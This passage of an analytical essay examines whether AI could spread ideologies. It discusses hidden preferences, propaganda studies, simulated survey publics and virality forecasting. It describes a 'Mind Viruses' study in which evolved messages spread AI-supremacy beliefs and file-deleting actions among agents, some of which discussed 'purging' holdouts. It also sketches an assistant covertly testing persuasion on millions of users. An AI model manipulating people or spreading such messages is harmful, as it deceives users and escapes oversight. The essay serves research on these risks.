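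Greater capability could weaken this limit, since Simon and Altay themselves expect more accurate models to gain some of the trust that people now give to experts. But people trust experts as advisers, and an adviser who openly promotes an ideology reveals a motive that gives them reason to doubt its advice. The AI could hide its motive, as the accounts on r/ChangeMyView hid their identity by posing as, among other things, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. A more capable AI could tell such lies better, but the fellow activists it invented still couldn't join a picket line in person.

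### Beliefs that belong to a group

Some beliefs also show which side a person is on. Giving one up may mean losing friends, and a good argument does not make up for that. Group loyalty also affects which sources people listen to. Simon and Altay cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. They expect people to dismiss AI when it disagrees with them, much as conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia.

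Rand told AFP that his results contradict the dominant view that people ignore facts which conflict with their identity (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). Chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. The chatbots were usually polite and gave evidence, and those that could not use facts were much less persuasive. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the US.

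These results are evidence that partisans can respond to argument, but weaker evidence that an AI could detach people from a group. About one American in 25 changed their stated voting intention, which someone can do without telling any friends. Adopting an ideology usually takes more than that, and if Coppock and Green are right that social circles hold belief systems together, a convert whose circle stays the same will feel a constant pull back toward their old beliefs.

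An AI could get around this by giving converts a new social circle, either by keeping them company itself or by introducing them to each other, as churches and political parties do. More intelligence would probably help, but this work is closer to organising than to arguing, and the conversation experiments do not measure it.

### Rival messages

If one side's AI moves a group of voters four points to the left and the other side's moves them four points back, neither side gains anything. Doubling the persuasive power of both AIs doesn't change that. Greater intelligence overcomes this limit only if one side has more of it than the other or reaches people the other doesn't. The limit therefore depends more on who has capable AI and how widely they can use it than on how capable AI becomes.

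The argument has two gaps. Few forms of persuasion face more organised opposition than election campaigns, but a new religion or way of living may have no opponents until it is already growing. Simon and Altay also allow that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, though they see no reason it should work better than human content even there.

An average can also stay the same while people's views change a lot. If half of a population moves 10 points left and the other half moves 10 points right, the average doesn't change, but two groups that started together are now 20 points apart. Both ideologies have gained support, which is close to what Kokotajlo feared.

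### Outcomes that nobody can forecast

As Granovetter's two crowds illustrate, a forecast can depend on a single person's threshold, and people may not know their own. Intelligence helps someone use information better, but it does not supply information that nobody has. This lack of information looks like the most durable of the five limits, at least on precise planning.

The usual answer is that a planner who can try many things doesn't need a forecast. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a theoretical paper, proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Yet such a message is easy to adopt once someone else supplies it. This gives some support to the idea that whoever can search more should have an advantage. But the proof also applies to machines, so the hardest cases would stay hard for an AI. It deals only with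 messages, not with how adoption spreads through a population.

The value of many attempts depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. If each has an independent 1% chance of starting a lasting movement, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance. But if no attempt can succeed unless a society is in crisis, and the chance of a crisis in the period is 10%, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 10%, however many attempts the AI makes. The AI could wait longer or try in many countries, but each failure would still use up some attention and might alert opponents.

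Spreading a particular doctrine is much harder than spreading whichever one catches on. A planner with no preference can drop doctrines that fail and support those that grow. A planner committed to one doctrine can vary the slogans, the messengers and the order in which it introduces ideas, but if it changes the doctrine too much, it ends up spreading a different one.

### Where the two sides disagree

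To some extent the two sides have different cases in mind. Simon and Tadepalli write mostly about campaigns that try to move many voters before an election. Barnes and Amodei imagine an AI that spends months or years in people's daily lives. Both could be right about their own case. Their factual disagreements come down to five questions, one for each of the skills that spreading an ideology requires:

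1. **Detecting receptivity.** Can an AI identify beliefs that people are ready to adopt but have not expressed, and do those people later adopt them more often than others do?
2. **Choosing ideas.** Can it pick out the ideas that will catch on before anyone releases them, more reliably than human experts can? If not, how many attempts does it need to find one, and does that idea still carry the intended doctrine?
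3. **Winning and keeping adherents.** When nobody has paid people to listen, how many of those an AI persuades still hold the belief months later, make sacrifices for it and recruit others?
4. **Using events.** Can an AI create or amplify an event that brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, or do the events that matter mostly have causes beyond its control?
5. **Sustaining the effort.** Does an AI-run campaign keep gaining adherents over many months while rivals with similar AI answer it and platforms try to remove it?

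## Can an AI find out what people are ready to believe?

Some receptivity is visible in what people already post online. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, the right-wing accounts attacked Islam and the left-wing ones posted about police brutality. Linvill and Warren (2023) point out in *Paths to Influence* that such ideas were already circulating on social media, so the agency only had to make them more prominent. Finding ideas like these takes a great deal of reading, which AI can do for little money. Latent receptivity is harder to find because people conceal it or don't know they have it.

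### Why people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran models this concealment in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person has a private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the one they express to others. The more supporters a side has, the greater the rewards for supporting it in public. But professing a view you don't hold is uncomfortable, and more so the further it is from your private preference. People falsify their preferences when the rewards outweigh the discomfort.

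Let $x$ be a person's private preference, from 0 for backing the government to 1 for backing the opposition, and let $S$ be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition in public. Siding with the government is then worth $f(1-S)+N(1-x)$ to them, and siding with the opposition is worth $F(S)+N(x)$, where $f$ and $F$ are the social rewards and $N$ is the comfort of being honest. The person switches to the opposition when the second sum exceeds the first.

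Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that $f$ and $F$ are the same, that everything rises in a straight line, and that reputation counts twice as much as honesty. The two sums are then equal when

$$S = 0.75 - 0.5x$$

and that value of $S$ is the person's threshold. Someone at $x=0.5$ joins the opposition once half the population has, while someone at $x=0.9$ needs only 30%. Now imagine that everyone's private view drifts from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years while visible opposition stays at 5%. Nobody says anything different in public, so an AI that read every word they published would find no change. But a protest movement of 30% of the population, which would have stalled at the start of the decade, would now bring in everyone else.

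A secret ballot would reveal the drift but not the thresholds, because those also depend on how much each person cares about reputation relative to honesty. Someone at $x=0.9$ who cared about both equally would join at 10%, but would wait for 40% if reputation counted four times as much. People may not know how they weigh the two. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on abrupt and unpredictable social change* (2019), Sunstein, a legal scholar, says that participants in the Iranian Revolution were amazed that they had taken part.

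Well-informed people have a poor record of spotting such moments. Kuran describes a CIA study from September 1977 that found the shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, publicly predicted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the shah would survive. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Lenin as a man who waited years for a crisis. In early 1917, he told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the tsar fell within weeks. Both leaders were badly wrong about the timing, even though Kuran credits revolutionary leaders with an exceptional ability to detect a regime's weakness.

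Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Outsiders were little better at predicting what would happen. In surveys collected by Scheuch in *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 7% of West Germans expected reunification in the foreseeable future in 1983, and only 23% did in 1989. Communist governments ran opinion polls, but Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of results carried an instruction to researchers not to show it even to friends. This secrecy kept citizens from learning how many others agreed with them, and the region's leaders were as surprised as everyone else despite the polls.

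The theory is hard to refute, because almost any sudden change can look afterwards like the release of hidden preferences. Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were surprises of this type, but both votes were close, so ordinary polling error might explain much of the surprise. People's later accounts of what they believed are little help. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a post on Utopia, You Are Standing in It, summarises Kuran's article as saying that people who join a revolution late later claim they had always opposed the old regime. Sunstein reports on Substack that several people recently told him they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. Some of them probably did hide their views before, but others may be hiding their support for the programmes now that opinion has turned.

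The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from surveys taken in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everyone thought the government invincible. But those protesters answered after they had won. An AI trained on memoirs and interviews would learn what people were once ready to believe from similarly unreliable recollections.

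### What Nazi radio achieved

Looking for receptive people is worthwhile only if propaganda works better in some places than in others. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested whether it does by comparing German districts with better and worse access to radio, before and after the Nazis took control of broadcasting in 1933. Before the takeover, the Weimar government broadcast its own political news, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. Afterwards, radio helped the Nazis enrol party members, and later incited antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews.

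The antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of strong antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters to a propagandist. Suppose half the population lives in receptive towns, where a broadcast wins over six people in every hundred, and half lives in towns where it puts off four in every hundred. Broadcasting everywhere produces a net gain of one person per hundred across the whole population, while broadcasting only in the receptive towns gains three, because it puts nobody off elsewhere.

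Reception depends on things like distance from a transmitter, so the study's comparison is fairer than one between people who chose to listen and people who didn't, though it was not a randomised experiment. The study is less informative about latent receptivity, because the antisemitism that made propaganda effective had a public history that a propagandist could have found in an archive. An AI could often find similar history in old election results, court cases and local newspapers, without learning anyone's private thoughts.

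### Simulated publics

To find receptivity that has left no such record, researchers have tried using AI to stand in for the public. They give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman with a degree, and have it answer a survey as that person would. They repeat this with many descriptions to build what they call a "silicon sample", then compare the totals with a real survey. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), Argyle and colleagues made the method popular in 2023 by reproducing broad patterns in American political surveys.

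The same method can predict the result of an experiment. The model answers once as a person who has seen a message and once as a person who hasn't, and the average difference is the predicted effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), using 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, found that the correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower for 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions at once), but still comparable to that of experts.

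A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effect sizes are right, because a model that exactly doubled every effect would still score a perfect 1. GPT-4 overestimated effects about twofold, according to the economist Steve Bickley. It was better at predicting which of two messages would work than how well either would work.

Newer models forecast much better than GPT-4. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, and compared the models' forecasts with results released after their training data ended. The models had no web access. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale if people's answers had a standard deviation of 25.

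Most interventions do very little, so even a forecaster who always guessed zero would be close most of the time. Astra's average squared error was still 47% lower than that of guessing zero and 39% lower than that of guessing the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also found that models were fairly good at giving wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Those ranges would help a campaigner decide which guesses to test on real people.

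In 2024, Park and colleagues simulated particular people instead of demographic groups. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, the model would get 68% right.

### Where the simulations fail

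Models are much worse at imitating individuals when they have no interview to work from. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with a simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On questions about American social attitudes, the best model only matched the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method.

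The models also stereotyped people. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. When the task was to find the group most likely to hold a view, the models picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. This is a serious fault when searching for latent receptivity, because a campaign would most want to find people whose private views don't match their group's reputation.

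Simulated people also resemble each other too much. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions as members of 20 demographic groups, 20 times for each group. The answers varied far less than those of real people. In a threshold model, the outcome can depend on a few unusual people, and a simulation that leaves them out would then predict that the ideology won't spread.

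Gong and colleagues partly overcame the failures of role-play by asking the model what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of asking it to play a person. This came closer to the real distribution in 77% of comparisons, and the error in the spread of answers shrank to about a tenth. Vivalt's models also forecast effects directly, without simulating individuals. A capable AI may therefore have little need to simulate a public, so the failures of role-play may be weaker evidence about its abilities than they seem.

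Errors about minority views are harder to fix. Earlier studies reviewed by Gong and colleagues found that models represent minority groups less accurately and default to the outlook of educated, better-off people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views, and advises against using them in place of human surveys for consequential decisions. These errors would matter most in small or marginal groups, where many ideologies begin.

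Predicting opinions is also easier than predicting what people will do about them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among the simulated ones, depending on the prompt. The simulations seemed to overstate how much belief leads to action, an error that would badly mislead anyone looking for adherents. Li and Ji used small models from several generations ago, so the size of the error is probably out of date. But they also found that the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the predicted effects less accurate in eight cases out of nine, so realistic answers are not a good reason to trust a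 simulation's predictions.

An AI may also misjudge opinions that formed after its training data was collected. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data, and Bickley expects emerging issues and fast-moving events to be a weak spot. Vivalt's results show that models can now forecast the results of studies they have never seen, but many of those studies probably tested familiar kinds of intervention. Responses to a cash grant change slowly, whereas a scandal may change how people respond to a doctrine overnight. An AI could learn about the scandal through web search, but it would find only what people are willing to say about it in public.

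### From predicted answers to unmet demand

Forecasting how people will answer a question is different from discovering a question nobody has thought to ask. Vivalt's models started from a plan in which someone had already thought up the intervention and named the people and the outcome, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

An AI could do that work too, by inventing thousands of candidate beliefs and forecasting the response to each. But real unmet demands are probably rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 candidates would meet one, and that the AI correctly classifies 95% of those 10 and 95% of the rest. It would flag 9 or 10 of the real ones along with about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged candidates would meet a real demand. These figures are invented, and 95% is generous. Even so, cutting 10,000 ideas to about 500 would be a big help to someone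 who could then test them on real people, though far less help to someone who had to rely on the list without testing it.

Forecasts of average effects can also miss messages that convert only a few people. If a message converted one person in a hundred, moving them three standard deviations, and left everyone else unmoved, the average would shift by 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than Astra's median error. A forecast that is excellent by the standards of economics could therefore miss the effect, even though converting one person in a hundred would be a major success for a new ideology. Some people may also have more influence than others. In Kuran's model, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in an isolated region, but they count equally in a survey.

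Accurate survey predictions are therefore only weak evidence that an AI could discover unmet demand. They count for something because models must have learned something general about what moves people to forecast unfamiliar studies at all. In a direct test, an AI and human experts would separately record which unexpressed beliefs they expect particular groups to be ready to adopt, and researchers would then introduce those beliefs to some people and not others. The studies above instead tested forecasts of effects and answers that researchers had already decided to measure.

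### What people tell a chatbot

Private conversations might give an AI better evidence than any simulation. Kuran's definition of a private preference suggests judging these conversations by how close they come to a secret ballot. Someone typing alone at home has no neighbours to please, so most of the rewards for falsifying their preferences are missing. Many people do confide in chatbots, as the figures in Harvard Gazette showed.

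Conversations also have advantages over a ballot. Nobody has to choose the questions beforehand, so people can bring up a discontent that no pollster has thought of. People also come back for months, so an AI might detect a slow drift in private views as it happens, even if public statements conceal it, as they do in Kuran's model. Park and colleagues' interviews suggest that a model can infer a good deal about a person's other opinions from two hours of talk, and regular users talk to a chatbot for far longer. But those participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to describe their lives, whereas most people open a chatbot for help with practical tasks, such as writing an email.

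Users who suspect that the company or the police can read their conversations with an AI have good reason to hide their views. Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition under Hitler and replied that whether a man says he opposes something depends on "where, and when, and to whom". The suspicion of being monitored will be strongest under repressive governments, where people have the most to hide, so these conversations would be least reliable as evidence of what people believe in the places most like Eastern Europe before 1989.

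Even candid conversations are hard to interpret. Someone who asks about a sect may be interested in joining, researching a novel or worried about their child. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so if a user's view grows stronger over a long conversation, the chatbot may have helped strengthen it. An AI could also know that someone privately dislikes the government without knowing how many others would have to march before that person joined them. Researchers could find out how much these problems matter by comparing what the same people tell a chatbot, what they tell a pollster and what they later do.

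An outsider running a campaign can't read people's conversations with other companies' assistants and would have to rely on public posts, surveys and forecasts. A company that runs a popular assistant, a government that can compel it to hand over its logs, or an assistant with aims of its own would have much better access. These actors would probably gain more from learning where and when to introduce an idea than from rewording it for each person, since experiments have found only a small benefit from personalised messages.

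## Can it pick ideas that will catch on?

A campaigner can find an idea that will spread either by predicting which one will catch on (foresight) or by releasing many variants and keeping the ones that spread (selection). A publisher uses foresight to accept one manuscript in a hundred, and selection if it prints a hundred cheap books and reprints whatever sells. Selection can work without understanding why people like something, but it takes many trials and a reliable way to score them.

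### The same songs in eight worlds

When a song or a doctrine becomes popular, nobody can rerun history to check whether it would do so again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by letting the same songs compete in several separate groups. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

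The choices of the people who saw no counts served as a measure of quality, meaning how much this audience liked each song without influence from others. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular songs less popular, than they were among those people. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between groups of people choosing on their own. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices harder to ignore, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

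Every world had the same songs and a similar crowd, so nobody could have predicted from either which songs would do best in which world. Salganik and colleagues suspect this is why experts so often fail to predict hits, and it would limit an AI in the same way. They also point out that success looks predictable in retrospect, because people who can see each other's choices end up agreeing. An AI that learned from the history of successful movements would be learning from a single world, and could easily credit a movement's doctrine for success that was due to luck.

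Adopting an ideology is very different from downloading a free song, and the difference probably makes an ideology's success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment, and people rely most on each other's example when a belief is risky or demanding. But better songs did do better on average, so an AI that could only weed out the worst ideas would still improve its odds.

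A campaigner can also falsify the popularity counts. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity, so that visitors saw false information about what others had chosen. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. A campaigner can therefore manipulate some of what looks like luck to a forecaster, at least until someone exposes the deception.

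### Before launch and after

Claims that an AI can predict what will go viral often confuse two tasks. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguish predictions made before anything has spread from "peeking", which uses early results to predict later ones. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but it comes too late to improve the film.

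They treat success as a mixture of skill and luck. "Skill" here covers every stable quality of an idea and the person who posts it, and luck is everything else. Let $F$ be the share of the variation in success that would remain among items with equal skill. Even a forecaster who knew each item's skill exactly could explain only

$$R^2 = 1 - F$$

of the variation. If luck accounts for half of it, nobody can do better than 0.5.

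Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would retweet each of 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. Information about the content explained less than 5% of the variation, even when it included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the user's past success raised this to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete data, and nothing else they added made much difference.

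The figure for content is weak evidence about today's AI. The model's inputs included the website a link led to, its subject area and when the user posted it, but not whether the tweet was funny or the argument any good. The researchers therefore also simulated cascades on an artificial network of seven million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect information. Predictions could be much better there, but only if the items hardly differed in quality and the forecaster was given the exact quality of each. Small errors in that information sharply lowered the limit on accuracy, and the researchers concluded that realistic limits are probably not far from what they had already achieved.

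Averages are much easier to predict than individual cases. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, although its predicted averages matched the real ones almost perfectly. Predicting averages is useful to someone who plans to release hundreds of ideas, but much less so to someone who wants to spread one particular doctrine.

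Predictions improve a lot once something has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) took photos that had been reshared at least five times on Facebook and predicted whether each would reach ten reshares. The model was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 78% of the time using only how quickly the first reshares arrived, but 55.8% using only the content of the photo and its caption. When different people uploaded the same photo, the copies spread to very different extents. Even so, after seeing the first reshares of ten copies, the model could pick the one that would spread most about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

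These are mostly predictions about the next step. About half of the photos that reached a given size went on to double. If that held at every size, only about one in 1,000 photos with five reshares would ever reach 5,000, and Cheng and colleagues found that the very beginning of a large cascade is little help in predicting its final size. Judging by early speed might even lead a campaigner to drop an ideology that would have caught on later, because a belief that needs reinforcement could spend years in a few close-knit groups before it spreads further.

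### Language models as forecasters

Language models can judge a post's tone, which older prediction models could not, but this hasn't always made them better at predicting popularity. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit posts that shared the same or similar YouTube videos under different titles, controlling for factors such as timing. GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at picking the more popular post. A version of BERT, a much older and smaller language model, reached 74% accuracy after training on examples.

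*Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust et al., 2025) tested whether eight small open models could predict which Reddit posts would reach the top fifth for both upvotes and comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.333 and 0.399. Giving the same answer every time would score 0.333 on a test with equal numbers of viral and ordinary posts, so this is a very poor result, especially since the models could see each post's first-hour upvotes. Two models that were trained on the task and also saw the images scored 0.436 and 0.475.

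Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) got the best result, in *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*. They converted YouTube videos into written descriptions and gave these to a language model along with some labelled examples. The model was 82% accurate, compared with 80% for a neural network trained on the task, and combining the two gave 85.5%. But every video in the test had already appeared on a list of trending videos, and the model only had to distinguish the biggest global hits from the smallest local ones. The videos dated from 2021 to 2023 and the language models from 2024, so the models may have been trained on text about some of the hits. Language models therefore narrowly beat a trained baseline on the easiest of these three tasks and did worse on the other two. *AutoCas*, another system from 2025, uses language models to predict the size of a cascade,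 but it needs data on how the cascade starts.

All of these models are far behind the best ones of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's success at forecasting experiments suggests that newer models would better judge what appeals to people. That would bring them closer to the limit that luck imposes but would not raise it.

Even a limited ability to predict which doctrines will catch on would save a lot of work. As a made-up example, suppose that one doctrine in 1,000 catches on, and that an AI can draw up a shortlist on which one in 100 does. If each launch succeeds or fails independently, someone choosing at random needs about 690 launches for an even chance of at least one success, while someone using the shortlist needs about 69. Predictions like these could make trial and error practical, even if they were too unreliable to replace it.

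### Breeding ideas among AI agents

A campaigner might find a contagious idea without understanding why it spreads, by varying messages and keeping the ones that catch on, much as the measles virus evolved. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates a social network where artificial agents evolve their messages. The agents that represent AI post more often, evolve faster and have more influence over what the network recommends. With these advantages, they received 80% to 95% of the views, and those designed for propaganda typically won half of the simulated humans over to an extreme belief. The researchers built in these advantages, and no real people took part. The simulation can therefore show what would follow from such advantages, but not whether AI would have them or whether people would respond as the simulated humans did.

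Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested selection on real language models instead. A mind virus is an idea or goal that spreads among AI agents because those that adopt it pass it on. The researchers, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, found it difficult to predict what would make a message contagious, even though they could examine and test the models as much as they liked. They therefore used an evolutionary search. A language model wrote variations on a set of starting messages, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model then varied the best ones again over several generations.

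They used four ideologies. Two were mostly benign: concern for whale welfare and concern for AI welfare. The other two were the supremacy of one country (with results averaged across China, America and Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans.

In the first experiment, six agents worked as a team on a coding project. One of them was instructed at the start to hold the ideology and spread it, and could only send messages to the others. Each agent kept a private memory file, which another language model read at the end and scored from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, meaning its notes clearly advocated the ideology. This test is stricter than asking an agent what it thinks right after a conversation, but it still measures what the agent wrote down more than what it would do later.

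The whale ideology spread well in a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, a small model made by Anthropic. Agents that were meant to be coding began planning software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideologies generally spread less. AI supremacy took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that had joined often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not, although seriously harmful actions were rare. In another version of the experiment, the first agent could reach only one teammate, which had to pass the idea on to everyone else, and the ideologies usually did not get past that teammate.

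The second experiment tested whether an idea could travel further. Two agents exchanged messages briefly, then kept only what they had saved in their files. Each infected agent then met new agents, in a chain of up to ten steps. If an infected agent passes the idea on in half of its meetings, the idea keeps spreading as long as each agent meets more than two others.

Most of the ideologies that had evolved in the coding team did badly in the chain. AI supremacy and German supremacy failed to infect even the first new agent, and the ones that spread left only faint traces of the original beliefs. The researchers had to rerun the evolutionary search inside the chain, this time rewarding messages that both spread and kept their ideology. Some of the new messages stayed mostly intact over many steps, but many did not.

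The messages spread just as well after they were diluted. One about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a custom of treating each new agent as real. Another, about American dominance, came to be about the computer system the agents ran on. Each agent retold the message in its own words, usually making it more acceptable, and mixed it with its existing instructions to be helpful. Messages kept their content better when agents copied them word for word, which may be one reason religions have scriptures and creeds.

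Upton Sinclair had the same problem with *The Jungle*, and it is serious for anyone trying to spread a particular doctrine by selection. Rewarding the right content helped in the second search. But the researchers could question every infected agent about its beliefs, while a campaigner would have to keep surveying converts several steps away from anyone the campaign had contacted.

More capable models were not always harder to infect. The researchers also evolved messages to get agents to take actions, from advertising a digital coin to deleting files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted these completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents that had a task often turned to it and didn't pass the message on, while agents with no task or defined personality were easier to infect.

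The simplest and most effective defence was a short paragraph warning agents about ideas that promote their own spread. It stopped the action messages completely. The researchers then ran the search against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had received the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, nothing had spread beyond the first new agent. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

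A better search might find more than these results suggest. The language model that wrote the variations nearly always made the urge to spread explicit, which is what agents had been warned to look out for. For one harmful action, the original search found nothing that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, but a more capable model succeeded after reading transcripts of its failed attempts and revising its message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, and that this could change as networks of agents grow.

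### Belief systems that nobody planned

If beliefs can spread through chatbots without a planner, a campaigner might be able to rely on selection for some of the work. In 2025, some users reported that their chatbots had adopted mystical "spiral" personas. Papadopoulos and colleagues point to a September 2025 post by Adele Lopez about personas that talked about persisting and spreading, which Lopez called "parasitic" AI. The personas' language resembled that of the evolved mind viruses, which were full of references to resonance, consciousness and memory.

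Chatbots that used the same strange language, such as talk of resonance, could have arrived at it independently, without users passing one belief system between them. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked models to write new messages of this kind, without any evolution, the same themes turned up about as often as in the evolved ones. The themes are also common when models talk to themselves at length. Removing them usually made messages, especially harmful ones, spread somewhat less well, so the themes may help messages spread. User reports also cannot show how common these personas were or how many people kept believing in them.

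Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left much better records. It had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Their posts in 2026 included some about a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which took its imagery from crustaceans moulting their shells. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of Moltbook posts running to March 2026 for ideas that had spread from agent to agent. After they removed one large spam campaign, about 700,000 posts remained. Roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 accounts, looked like attempts to start something that would spread itself.

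Hardly any succeeded. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at the same steady rate produced most of the messages, and everyone else stopped soon after they did. Crustafarianism was the closest to an exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a little while after its main promoter slowed down. But one agent had written most of the posts, and fewer than ten posts by other agents included the instructions for joining. Crustafarianism also became popular among people on the wider internet, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners told them to.

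It therefore fails the test of whether each adherent recruits at least one other, which makes it a fad with an energetic promoter. It is also a weak example of a belief system without a planner, since someone wrote its teachings and someone, or some agent, kept advertising them. The researchers also built a small imitation of Moltbook and tried to evolve messages that would spread there. Their usual search failed, partly because the agents were more suspicious of social media and partly because unrelated posts crowded the messages out.

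### From agents to people

"Mind Viruses" is a poor small-scale model of how an ideology would spread among people. The agents in the chain usually started with no history, no friends and no particular task. They had also learned in training to follow instructions, and could store the new belief in a file that became part of their instructions the next time they started. One conversation was often enough to infect them, whereas people rarely adopt a contested belief that quickly. The short warning probably also works much better on agents than on people, since some people still join cults despite generations of warnings.

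The method might carry over to humans even if the results don't. It mainly requires many trials, which are quick and cheap with agents. An encounter in the chain lasted ten turns for each agent. If it took six months to see whether human converts had stayed and recruited others, 15 generations of selection would take seven and a half years. Running more trials at once would let a campaigner test more variants in each generation, but wouldn't make each generation shorter.

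Luck makes it even harder to pick ideas that will catch on. Suppose that one variant in 100 is contagious and catches on in half of its trials, while the others catch on one time in 20. Only about 9% of the variants that succeed in a single trial are the contagious kind, compared with 91% of those that succeed three times in a row. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a mediocre message sometimes got a perfect score by chance, so they retested the winners on longer chains with new agents.

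A campaigner can't reset a country in that way. People who have heard one version of a doctrine will judge the next version differently, journalists may notice the trials, and events between trials change what people want to hear. Starting again in another town or country would reach people who haven't heard the earlier versions, but those people would differ from the first group, and a version that succeeds in one place might fail in another. Even Music Lab, which asked little of its participants, needed more than 14,000 of them to compare 48 songs.

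Simulated people could replace some of these trials, since an AI can question thousands of them in an afternoon and rerun the test as often as needed. But selection can favor doctrines that exploit the simulation's errors. For example, if simulated people are too quick to act on their beliefs, the winning doctrines will tend to be those that benefit most from this error, and the more variants the AI tries, the more of its winners will be flukes. Simulations would be more reliable for discarding hopeless variants than for choosing a winner, and the remaining variants would still need trials on real people.

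The agent experiments apply best to an AI assistant that talks privately with millions of people. It could try different versions of an idea on separate groups and repeat the promising trials with people who had not heard any version, all without the public seeing the failures. It could quickly learn which versions kept people talking and which changed what they said. It would learn much less about whether those people later persuaded their friends, because most of that would happen in conversations the assistant wasn't part of.

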